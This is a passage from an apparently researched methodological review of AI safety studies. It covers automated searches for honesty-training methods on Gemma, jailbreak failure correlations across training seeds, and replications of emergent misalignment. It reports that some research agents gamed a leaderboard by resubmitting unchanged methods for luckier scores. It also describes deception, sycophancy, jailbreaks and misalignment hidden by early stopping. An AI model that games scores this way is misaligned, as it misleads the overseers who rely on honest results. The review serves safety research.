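The agent that devised the winning method named it "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing". The method first records Gemma's answers to neutrally worded questions. It then repeats the questions with added pressure, such as the offer of a $200 tip for saying what the user wants to hear, and trains Gemma to give the recorded answers anyway.

Other examples put a false statement, such as that the capital of Australia is Sydney, in a passage that Gemma has to continue. The program trains Gemma to make a short correction and then state the truth. Each false statement is paired with a true one in otherwise identical wording, which Gemma should continue without a correction. Without these pairs, Gemma could learn to contradict whatever a user writes. Further examples teach it to keep following ordinary requests about format and to answer ordinary prompts as before. The final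 set has 2,000 to 2,600 examples, and training changes only a small group of added weights.

The agent had to finish its write-up before seeing any results, so it could not fit its explanation to them. It predicted that the twins would force Gemma to respond to whether a statement was true rather than to the presence of pressure. That is plausible, but comparing the trained model with the untrained one can't confirm it, because they differ by the whole training package and not only the twins. A better control would be a copy of Gemma trained on everything except the twins. The best human proposal for the same task also trained Gemma to stick to the answers it gave without pressure. It had no twins, but it included examples in which the pressure pushed towards the truth.

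Chen and colleagues came closer to this for sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's stated opinion, by repeating the search with restrictions on what the agents could use. When the agents could choose any data but had to use plain supervised fine-tuning, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap. Letting them also train the model towards the answer probabilities of a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7%, and without restrictions they reached 26.4%. So the training objective seems to matter more than the data for this behaviour. But each figure comes from a single search, and the methods were compared only on the benchmarks the agents were tuning for.

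### Picking the best of 163 methods

The agents proposed 163 methods for deception, and the best scored 82%, probably partly through luck. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of five points, the highest score would be about 13 points above the true value on average. This selection bias arises even if each score is an unbiased measurement.

The bias in the real study may well be smaller than in this example, because some methods were better than others and could win for that reason. But Chen and colleagues say that the winning scores are biased upwards, since each is the best of roughly 150 noisy ones. Some agents tried to exploit the noise by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods across all the searches as cheating, and 26 of those involved this kind of resubmission.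 One agent described it in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of these attempts reached the top three of its leaderboard, and none became a reported winner.

Anthropic adds in its summary of the study that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap on average over several runs, so the 82% is unlikely to have come from one lucky search. The average is still inflated by selection bias, though, because it uses only the best method from each run.

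Selection also makes it harder to compare the agents with people. Six experienced safety researchers proposed methods for deception, which closed 20% of the gap on average, according to Anthropic. Chen and colleagues put the top human scores at 51% and 68%, and the agents took 9.7 hours to beat the higher one. But the researchers couldn't see any results or revise their proposals, while the agents learned from every failure over dozens of attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

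### Tests the agents never saw

The usual remedy for selection bias is to test the winning method on a benchmark that wasn't used to choose it. Chen and colleagues held out one benchmark for each behaviour and hid it from the agents. For deception this was DeceptionBench, which gives the model a different kind of incentive to deceive. For all ten behaviours, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If the methods had no effect on the hidden benchmarks and the ten results were independent, the chance of this would be about one in a thousand.

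For the next two tests, however, Chen and colleagues chose, from the leading methods on each leaderboard, the one that scored highest on the hidden benchmark. DeceptionBench therefore helped to select the final deception method, so it is no longer a held-out evaluation of that method. They acknowledge this and rely on a separate test, an auditing tool called Petri. In a Petri audit, one language model generates a situation designed to elicit the bad behaviour from the target and talks to it for one, three or five turns. A judge then rates the target's worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The deception method also did better than no training in these audits. It reduced deception on DeceptionBench, too, when Chen and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-9B, a model from the same family that is 4.5 times as large.

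The winner improved less in the audits than on the tuning benchmarks. Over 100 three-turn audits, the untrained Gemma had an average rating of 7.5 and the winner 5.65. The winner therefore closed 28% of the gap between 7.5 and a perfect rating of 1, compared with 82% on the tuning benchmarks. The two percentages are on different scales, and an audit that looks for the worst moment in a conversation is a harsher test than a list of questions. Even so, the audit results do not support reading "82% of the gap closed" to mean that most of Gemma's deception was gone.

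Chen and colleagues also audited three deception methods from lower on the leaderboard. One from the very bottom was rated 8.1, significantly worse than no training, although its score on the tuning benchmarks was slightly positive. This is evidence against the idea that any fine-tuning would have helped, but the study has no harmless-data control to rule that out. A method from the middle was rated 5.42, slightly better than the winner's 5.65 but well within the margin of error. The winner therefore beats the untrained model by nearly two points but shows no advantage over a mid-ranked method. Chen and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that nothing more can be learned from the tuning benchmarks and that a model this small can't learn more in half an hour of training. They tested only four methods for each of two behaviours, too few to tell which reason is right.

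The results would probably have carried over less well if the agents had tuned on a single benchmark. Chen and colleagues tried this for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document or web page. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it was tuned for. On two others the figures were −11.9% and 2.0%, so it made the model slightly worse on one and hardly changed it on the other. They then ran three larger searches on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, each using a different single benchmark. Every search did well on its own benchmark, but the average change on the unseen ones was close to zero. The three deception benchmarks are all parts of MASK, so they are less varied than "several benchmarks" suggests. This makes the improvement on DeceptionBench and in the audits more important as evidence.

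### What the method cost

A model that refuses every question never lies, so a fall in deception means little unless the model is still useful. Chen and colleagues tested each trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow explicit instructions. They rejected a method if the model's whole 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay below that of the untrained model.

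This is a loose requirement, because with 200 or 300 questions per test, a score can drop by roughly 11 to 13 points before the two intervals separate. Instruction-following fell for all ten winners. For the deception method it fell by between 9.5 and 12 points, even though that method included special examples to protect it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". They describe the methods as "preserving" general capability in their original report and, more accurately, as "largely preserving" it in the version on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog.

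Stricter limits on side effects can greatly reduce the measured benefit. In a week-long search on a 32-billion-weight model, the agents worked on ten behaviours at once, with audits providing the score. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model refuse harmless requests measurably more often. The best method that passed closed 22.9% of the deception gap. The highest-scoring method overall closed 48.6%, but was rejected because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

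### How far the result reaches

Gemma had already been trained as an assistant when the agents began, and it received no further training after their method. A company might instead apply such a method partway through training, then use reinforcement learning to make the model better at programming or office work. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so the effect could be smaller or absent in the company's final model.

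They also tried the approach on a much stronger model, where they could compare it with a rival method. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Their best set of about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap on ten behaviours, while the released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. That is very little data for such a close result, but the agents were tuning for Petri audits, so the audits were no longer an independent test. Anthropic's full training presumably also had aims beyond these ten behaviours, which the comparison does not measure.

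The study's title is a general causal claim about automated researchers, not about any one training method. The evidence that agents can find methods that help is that they succeeded at least once on each of ten behaviours. The evidence that the winning deception method reduces deception comes from only two models, Gemma-2-2B and its larger relative. In their abstract, Chen and colleagues limit the claim about agents to "well-characterized failures", meaning those that researchers can already measure.

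That restriction matters because of a general objection to automated safety research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn that such research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that a model is safe. Chen and colleagues answer that they used a benchmark, rather than fallible human judgment, to decide whether a method works. This protects against an agent that argues well for a bad method. It helps less if the benchmark measures deception poorly, and the single-benchmark searches produced large scores without any wider change in behaviour.

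### Training a seller to mislead less

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied deception that builds up over a conversation. In their main task, a language model plays a seller who wants a buyer to visit a house. The seller's instructions list five facts, such as that the house has a garage and that the neighbourhood isn't quiet. A second model plays a trusting buyer.

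Their measure, belief misalignment, is how much further the buyer's beliefs are from the truth at the end of the conversation than at the start, divided by the number of messages the seller sent. If the buyer starts with one wrong belief and ends with three after four messages from the seller, the value is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, before the researchers rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. A language model estimates what the buyer believes. In 60 conversations that people rated for deception, the measure had a correlation of 0.79 with their ratings, higher than the four other measures the researchers tried. The measure misses some omissions. If the buyer wrongly assumes from the start that the street is quiet and the seller never mentions the street, the buyer's belief doesn't change, so the seller isn't penalized.

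Abdulhai and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, with belief misalignment as a penalty. On conversations they had kept out of training, the most successful version scored 0.11. They report this as a 77.6% reduction, but that figure compares it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own assistant version, which scored 0.49. Their starting model was the plain version without Meta's assistant training. The paper has scores for several possible controls:

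| Control | Its score | Reduction to 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's assistant version | 0.49 | 78% |
| The starting model | 0.42 | 74% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.37 | 70% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on filtered data | 0.25 | 56% |

The second row shows the effect of the training on the model that received it. Elsewhere in the paper, the same starting model scores 0.37 on this task, which would make the reduction 70%. The last row matters most to a developer who could use the simpler method instead. The reduction is large whichever control is used, so the headline isn't misleading about the direction of the effect, but a reader could easily mistake 77.6% for the effect of the training itself.

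The trained model still deceives sometimes. Its deception score has a mean of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.21, and since no score can be below zero, some must be far above the mean. Its average task reward as a seller also fell from 0.52 to 0.40, whereas the model fine-tuned on filtered data stayed at 0.52. Abdulhai and colleagues don't consider this a significant sacrifice, though it could matter to a company using the model to sell houses.

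The researchers also tested the trained model on the same measure it had been rewarded for doing well on. Using new conversations guards against memorization, but the seller could still have learned habits that score well with the model estimating the buyer's beliefs without becoming more honest. A held-out evaluation of the kind Chen and colleagues used, with another measure or human judges, would have been stronger evidence.

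Abdulhai and colleagues trained and tested their model on the house task, and other results in the paper suggest that the task matters. Meta's assistant version is more deceptive than the plain model when selling a house (0.49 against 0.37), but far less deceptive when playing a nutritionist advising a patient (0.13 against 0.44). Meta's training seems to have increased deception in the first task and reduced it in the second. If Abdulhai and colleagues had trained and tested on nutrition advice instead, the assistant version would have had little deception to remove.

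## Repeating the same training run

In Chen and colleagues' search for honesty training methods, the winning method closed 82% of the deception gap in one trained copy of Gemma-2-2B. A second copy, trained on the same examples with the same settings, might have scored higher or lower just because it had a different random seed. Measuring how much the seed matters requires repeating the run with different seeds.

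### What a seed changes

In pretraining, a new seed changes the initial weights and the order of the training text. In fine-tuning, the model already has weights, so a new seed mostly changes the order of the examples. If developers train only a small group of added weights, as Chen and colleagues did, the seed also sets the starting values of the added weights.

Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on a small batch of examples. Two runs that get different first batches therefore begin the second step with different weights, and the difference can grow. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tracked this in language models with 14 million to 410 million weights, using five seeds for each size. Early on, the models became more alike because they were all learning how common each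 word is. Once they began to use context, they grew apart, although each was still getting better at predicting text. The larger models later slowly became more alike again, but the smallest did not. For rare words, the models' predictions differed more at the end of training than before it started.

Even two runs with the same seed can produce different models. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel and rounds as it goes, so the result can depend slightly on the order of the additions, which may vary between runs. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started three pretraining runs of a one-billion-weight model with the same seed, code and settings. The weights differed by a few parts in a million after one step and by about 2% after 100 steps. They also repeated one full pretraining run with its original seed.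 The repeat's final weights differed from the original's by 94% as much as those of a run with a different seed did, but the repeat predicted unfamiliar text about as well as the original.

### Which prompts get past a model's refusals

Chang and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether two models with the same pretraining data and the same safety training would fail on the same prompts. They used DataDecide, a public collection of models that covers 25 "data recipes". A data recipe is a pretraining dataset together with its makers' choices about how to filter and mix it, so it is only one part of a full training recipe. For each data recipe, the collection has three base models with different pretraining seeds, for a total of 75 models with one billion weights each.

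Chang and colleagues gave every base model the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on data that included safety examples, followed by preference optimization. They ran it twice from each base model, with a different seed each time, which produced 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a classifier judged whether each answer was a refusal. This gave every model a failure rate for each prompt.

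To compare two models, the team correlated their lists. The correlation is 1 if the two models' failure rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt, and 0 if they have no linear relation. Because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of a failure rate, even two identical models would have a correlation below 1. Chang and colleagues corrected for this with a standard formula:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ × ρ₂)

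Here r is the raw correlation, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two models' self-agreement, which measures how well a model's list matches the one it gives when it answers again. For example, a raw correlation of 0.930 becomes 0.984 if each model has a self-agreement of 0.945.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Prompts that nearly always defeat one model and also nearly always defeat the other |
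|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither data nor pretraining run | 0.779 | 58.7% |

"Nearly always" means at least nine times in ten. A new pretraining run on the same data lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 data recipes. The correlations are not percentages of agreement, and they can overstate the practical difference. On the 10% of prompts that one model failed most often, a model from another pretraining run on the same data failed about 7% less often.

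Chang and colleagues also checked whether classifier errors could explain the gap. Two models from one pretraining run often write nearly identical answers, so a classifier that mislabels one answer will probably mislabel the other, making the models look more alike than they are. When two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers by hand, models from one pretraining run were still more alike than models from different runs, though the estimate was imprecise. The gap also appeared with different safety data, and in models with 150 million and 300 million weights.

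The gap could also come from the seed, because models from one pretraining run share a pretraining seed. To test this, the team repeated one pretraining run in full twice with its original seed, and gave both repeats the same post-training. The correlation among models from the original run and its repeats was 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds on that data than to the 0.985 for models from one run. Sharing only the initial weights or only the data order made no detectable difference. Post-training was far more repeatable, and two models post-trained from the same base model with the same seed had a corrected correlation of almost exactly 1.

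Fine-tuning two copies of the same finished base model produces a well-matched pair, at least for refusals, but pretraining twice does not, even with the same seed. Attack results from one checkpoint are also limited evidence about other training runs. The most effective of 91 attack templates on one model was still the most effective in 67% of cases after post-training with a new seed, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. A company that trains its current model to resist the attacks that work best on it may therefore find that its next model has different weak points.

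Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, found a similar pattern for cognitive biases, such as judging a treatment differently when a doctor quotes its survival rate instead of its death rate. They fine-tuned two pretrained models on each other's fine-tuning data, with three seeds per combination, and measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. But the two pretrained models differed in design and data, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the pretraining run. According to Chang and colleagues, earlier work on the language model BERT found the opposite for ordinary language tasks, where a new fine-tuning seed changed individual predictions more than a new pretraining seed did. How much each stage matters seems to depend on the behaviour.

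### How often models fail

The data recipe had a much larger influence on how often a model failed overall. Chang and colleagues split the variance in average failure rate across the 150 models by source. The data recipe accounted for 49%, the base model within a data recipe for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. This is compatible with the earlier result because a correlation doesn't depend on the overall failure rate. If one model fails 10 percentage points more often than another on every prompt, their failure rates still have a correlation of 1.

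The three percentages are rough estimates, with 95% intervals of 12% to 70% for the data, 16% to 59% for the base model and 11% to 37% for the post-training seed. The base model could therefore matter more than the data. The percentages also depend on which data recipes the collection contains, since a more varied set would increase the share due to data. Because every model had the same kind of safety training, they don't measure how much that training reduced failures.

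A developer who compares two data recipes might train one model on each and keep the recipe whose model fails less often. Chang and colleagues found that this picked the wrong recipe in 23.4% of comparisons, judged by the average failure rate of all six models trained on each recipe. A single model's failure rate estimated its recipe's average with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, almost as large as the standard deviation between the recipes' averages (3.5 points). With three base models per recipe, the standard error fell to 1.99 points. A comparison of two training methods has the same problem if the methods differ by a few points and each was used to train only one model.

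The classifier often counted refusals as failures. It gave an average failure rate of 53%, compared with 28% after a correction based on human labels. The split of the variance uses the corrected rates, but the correction changed the split very little. The standard errors of 3.44 and 1.99 points are based on the uncorrected rates. It is less clear whether the results hold for current commercial models, which are far larger than one billion weights, or for deception, which the study didn't measure.

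### Seed variation compared with the effect of training

In some studies, changing the random seed changes the size of an effect but not its direction. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on two ordinary datasets that contained no safety-related questions. They used five seeds for each combination and measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but in the most extreme case harmfulness ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across the five runs. Some of that range comes from the test rather than the training, because the models' answers were generated partly at random. If all five models had the same underlying rate, this randomness alone would produce an average range of at most about five percentage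 points.

Seed variation can also be larger than the effects researchers are trying to measure. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks comparing datasets and training schedules. They then trained one version three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question Greek test. This range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or training they had measured, so they gave up five conclusions they had already written down. They kept one effect of 6.9 points because they had estimated it from 15 separately trained models. An effect smaller than the range between seeds can therefore be real, but researchers need more than a single pair of runs to establish it.

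The amount of variation across the same three runs depended on the measure. All three models almost always reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning was between 132 and 152 words long. But the share of answers that ignored the requested format was 10%, 41% and 3%, and the 41% came from the run with the lowest score. Seed variation measured for one behaviour therefore can't be used as an estimate for another, even in the same models.

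A single seed can also produce a convincing pattern by chance. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), the error score of a system built for an image-understanding competition fell steadily from 0.049 to 0.035 with more training examples. When its developers repeated the comparison with three new seeds, the average error stayed at about 0.040 whatever the amount of data.

Some safety interventions have effects much larger than the variation between seeds. In *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a new safety-training method lowered a measure of how much a model's safety depends on the format of the prompt from 23.8 to 11.9, averaged over three seeds. The drop was about five times the larger of the two spreads between seeds. *DACE* (2026) reports even larger margins for its main safety results on one model, and attributes some smaller differences in general ability to seed noise. Other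 effects appear only with some seeds. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found emergent misalignment consistently across seeds in only two of 12 open models.

### Counting models instead of answers

The sample size for a claim about a training method is the number of separately trained models, because even ten thousand answers from one model trained with the method are evidence from a single run. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats checkpoints from one run as repeated measurements of that run, and *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) never counts repeated samples from one checkpoint as extra runs.

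Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate the two kinds of noise. They work with a score for how well a system tells two kinds of image apart, but the same reasoning applies to a rate of deception. If each run gets its own sample of test questions,

variance of the average = (σ² + v) / n

where σ² is the variance between runs, v is the extra variance from using a limited number of questions, and n is the number of runs. More questions reduce only v. Suppose the true deception rates of different runs have a standard deviation of 4 points around an average of 20%. One run with 100 questions gives a standard error of about 5.7 points, and one run with 10,000 questions still gives 4.0. Four runs with 100 questions each give 2.8, from a total of only 400 answers.

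Researchers usually test the model from every run on the same questions. The result then applies to those questions, and extra runs cannot show whether a different test would have given a different result.

It also matters which stage of training researchers repeat. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) covers methods that make a trained model forget some of its data. It describes training several models from different seeds, then applying the forgetting method to each several times, also with different seeds. Chang and colleagues' figures show why it helps to repeat the earlier stage as well. Six post-trained models from a single base model would estimate a data recipe's average failure rate with a standard error of about 2.9 points, compared with 1.8 for six models from three base models and 1.4 for six models from six base models.

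If the treated model and its control come from the same base model, some of the variation between base models cancels out when estimating the treatment effect. But base models may also differ in how much the intervention changes them, and researchers can't detect this by repeating only the fine-tuning of one base model.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard formula to estimate how many runs a comparison needs:

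n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

Here n is the number of runs for each method, σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between the methods. With n runs per method, a test at the usual 5% level has a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Their three runs had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so they would have needed about 11 runs per method to detect a difference of 6.3 points and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points. But three runs give a very poor estimate of the standard deviation. Its 95% interval was 2.3 to 27.7 points, and over that interval the number of runs per method needed to detect the 6.3-point difference ranges from 3 to about 400.

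Showing that a method makes no difference can also take many runs. A comparison with two or three runs per method would probably miss a real difference, so finding no significant difference wouldn't show that, for example, honesty training leaves a model's other abilities unchanged. Knopov and Shvai recommend choosing in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and claiming equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. In their earlier experiment, two methods scored within 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, and the margin was 0.01. With two runs per method, the chance of establishing equivalence was about 3%. Even if the methods were identical, they would have needed twelve runs per method for an 80% chance.

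### The average run and the next run

A developer about to train one model wants to know how that run will turn out, which the average effect only partly predicts. Suppose a method lowers deception by an average of 10 points relative to the mean of the control runs, and the treated runs have a standard deviation of 8 points. If the treated runs are normally distributed, about 11% of them will show more deception than the control mean, because that mean is 10/8 = 1.25 standard deviations above the treated mean.

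More runs make the average more certain but don't make the runs themselves more alike. With n runs, an average improvement m and a standard deviation s, the two intervals are

for the average: m ± t × s / √n

for the next run: m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where t is a multiplier that is larger when there are fewer runs. For m = 10 and s = 8, and treating the control mean as known, the 95% intervals are:

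| Number of runs | Average improvement | Improvement in the next run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −9.9 to 29.9 | −29.7 to 49.7 |
| 10 | 4.3 to 15.7 | −9.0 to 29.0 |
| 100 | 8.4 to 11.6 | −6.0 to 26.0 |

After 100 runs, the developer can be confident that the method reduces deception on average, but should still expect about one treated model in nine to deceive more than the average control. The method did not necessarily make those models more deceptive, because about half of the control runs also deceive more than the control average. If the control runs also have a standard deviation of 8 points, a randomly chosen treated model will deceive more than a randomly chosen control about 19% of the time.

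The 11% assumes a normal distribution, which a handful of runs can't confirm. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had two scores close to 76 and one below 69, and they suspect that their training occasionally fails instead of varying evenly around an average. Suppose nine runs in ten improve by about 12.7 points and the tenth gets 14 points worse. The mean is still 10 and the standard deviation still 8, but under a normal distribution a result that bad would occur only about once in 700 runs. If researchers publish the result of every run, and not only the mean and standard deviation, readers can judge which pattern is more likely.

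### When no run has failed

A team may find that its method worked in every run. Suppose it counts a run as a failure if the treated model deceives more than the average control. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of three training runs fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 63%. With ten runs and no failures, it is 26%. The true rate may be far lower, but three successful runs can't rule out frequent failures. A method that fails in one run out of five will produce no failures in three runs about half the time. Bringing the bound below 5% would take 59 runs without a failure.

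A team can wrongly claim a much smaller upper bound by counting answers instead of training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that none of 1,000 pieces of reasoning from a model they had not yet fine-tuned was in Greek, which gives an upper bound of 0.3%. This bound holds for further answers from the same model to similar questions. But if a team collects 1,000 honest answers from one treated model, the 0.3% is not a bound on how often the training method fails, because the team has tried the method only once.

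A team's computing budget usually determines how many runs it can do, and at which stage. In Chang and colleagues' study, pretraining a one-billion-weight model took about 745 hours of processor time and post-training it took about 30. They cite another team's pretraining runs for a seven-billion-weight model, which took about 15,000 hours each on an older type of processor. A developer could post-train a small model 59 times in about the processor time of two or three pretraining runs. The resulting bound would apply only to the base model that all 59 runs started from.

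## Replication across model families and sizes

To learn whether an effect holds for other starting models, researchers have to repeat the experiment on them. They have done this for the claim that fine-tuning on narrow bad examples causes broad misalignment. The claim dates from 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Its answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight questions the team had selected, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). Most of the effect disappeared when the team presented the same code as material for a security course.

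Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models from four families, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They trained one copy of each starting model on insecure code and another on secure code. They did this with two seeds for all but one of the open models. Each trained copy then completed 240 sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. Another language model rated the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The effect is the secure copy's average rating minus the insecure copy's, so a positive number means the insecure code made the model less aligned.

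The effect appeared in GPT-4o, whose accuracy on a test of truthfulness was 83.0% after training on secure code and 63.5% after training on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect consistently in two of the 12 open models, counting only those in which it was statistically significant with both seeds. They therefore conclude that emergent misalignment is "far from universal". The table gives their results for seven of the models, with an asterisk for differences significant at the 5% level.

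| Model | Weights (billions) | First seed | Second seed | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | +3.06* | +4.42* | Consistent |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | +1.02* | +1.21* | Consistent |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | +1.34 | +2.29* | Inconsistent |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | +0.99 | +2.06* | Inconsistent |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | +0.34 | +1.00* | Inconsistent |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | +0.33 | −0.37* | No effect |
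| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −1.46 | −0.48 | No effect |

Schreiber and Goldstein write in one place that six models never showed the effect, but list seven in another. The seventh, Llama-3.1-8B, has a result for only one seed, so it could not have counted as consistent whatever that result was. The proportion is therefore better stated as two of 11.

### Counting significant results

Statisticians call this way of summarizing evidence vote counting, because each significant result counts as one vote regardless of its size. Qwen3-30B-Base's second difference of 1.00 points counts but DeepSeek-V3.1-Base's first difference of 1.34 does not, because the smaller difference was measured more precisely.

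Requiring significance on both seeds makes the problem worse. If a test has a 60% chance of detecting a real effect, two independent tests will both detect it only 36% of the time. Most affected models would then count as inconsistent or unaffected.

A significant result on only one seed also doesn't show that the effect differs between seeds. Llama-3.1-70B's first difference just missed significance (p = 0.051), which implies a standard error of about half a point. If the second difference is about as precise, the 1.07-point gap between the two differences has a standard error of about 0.7, so it could easily be noise. These tests also leave out variation between training runs, and two seeds are too few to estimate it well.

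The effect sizes are more informative than "two of 12". Of the 23 published differences, 19 are positive. After averaging the seeds for each open model, the median effect is about 0.25 points, and a few much larger effects raise the mean to about 0.7. So insecure code seems to have had little effect on most of these models and a large effect on a few.

### What the effect may depend on

An effect modifier is a background condition that changes the size or direction of an effect. Schreiber and Goldstein propose model size as one, since larger models had larger effects (r = 0.67 across the 13 models) and both consistent cases have more than 200 billion weights. But the correlation depends heavily on the largest models. Among the nine open models with fewer than 200 billion weights, the correlation between model size and the published differences is only about 0.3.

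Larger models often come from different families than smaller ones, and Schreiber and Goldstein also chose a separate learning rate for each model. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, so it could affect misalignment by itself. DeepSeek-V3.1 had an average effect of 3.74 points and its base version, which is the same size, had 1.82, so size can't explain that difference. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the correlation might come from one or two models or from differences between families.

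Models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment when trained on insecure code (r = −0.60), but initial alignment did not significantly predict the difference between the copies trained on insecure code and those trained on secure code (r = −0.15, p = 0.50). Well-aligned models may lose more alignment from any fine-tuning. Initial alignment would then modify the effect of fine-tuning in general, but not the effect of making the code insecure.

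Only one experiment has tested the effect of the learning rate. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o again at 0.03 times the default rate. The gap between the insecure and secure copies shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the training task of writing insecure code.

### Stopping early

The other proposed condition is training past the point where the model has mostly learned the task. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during the 40 steps of training. For each of the seven runs that had shown emergent misalignment, they looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure copy was not significantly worse aligned than the secure copy. These checkpoints had learned 93% of the task on average. The figure was at least 90% in five runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of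 overtraining.

This is useful evidence about timing, but a model that is "not significantly worse" isn't necessarily as well aligned. By the same rule, the full run of Llama-3.1-70B with the first seed would count as safe, although its insecure copy scored almost a full point lower. Schreiber and Goldstein also chose the checkpoints using the same benchmark they used to report success, so the result needs to be checked on a held-out evaluation.

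A checkpoint can also pass on one measure and fail on another. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with the second seed, the last safe checkpoint was step 36 on the alignment test but step 3 on the truthfulness test, when the model had learned only 5.9% of the task. A developer who stopped training at step 36 would have a model that passed the alignment test but was significantly less truthful than its secure twin.

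Schreiber and Goldstein also tested two early-stopped models with system prompts designed to bring out misalignment. When asked to behave evilly, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the secure copy and 74% for the fully trained one. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave 43–48% misaligned answers under several of these prompts, much closer to the fully trained copy (52–53%) than to the secure one (21–27%). In Qwen, early stopping seems to have hidden much of the misalignment instead of preventing it.

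### Other training data and other tests

When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice rather than insecure code, all 12 became significantly misaligned. Stopping early, at 90% of training progress, didn't prevent this in any of them. Medical advice overlaps with benchmark questions about harm, so some of the measured misalignment may be the trained behaviour itself and not a broader change. Still, the "two of 12" result is specific to insecure code and can't be a general rate for narrow bad data. They also cite work by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code but a rate of about 42% after training on medical data.

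Nadaf found a similarly weak result for insecure code in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before fine-tuning, the model gave no misaligned answers to the eight original questions. After fine-tuning on insecure code, 1.8–5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5–8.0% after fine-tuning on the same code with an educational framing. Fine-tuning therefore increased misalignment, but the educational framing, which greatly reduced it in GPT-4o, didn't reduce it here.

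In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on a wider range of data, with 13 datasets that included incorrect financial advice, false statements and wrong mathematics. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 items on eight behaviours, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out items on the same subject as the training data, so a model trained to write insecure code isn't counted as broadly misaligned for writing malware. They measured the shift in each behaviour as the increase in misbehaviour divided by the largest increase possible, much like the closed fraction in Chen and colleagues' study. If a model deceives in 60% of its answers before fine-tuning and 77% after, the shift is 0.17/0.40, or about 0.43. Twelve of the 13 datasets had a benign version with the same prompts and good answers, and training on those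 produced shifts close to zero.

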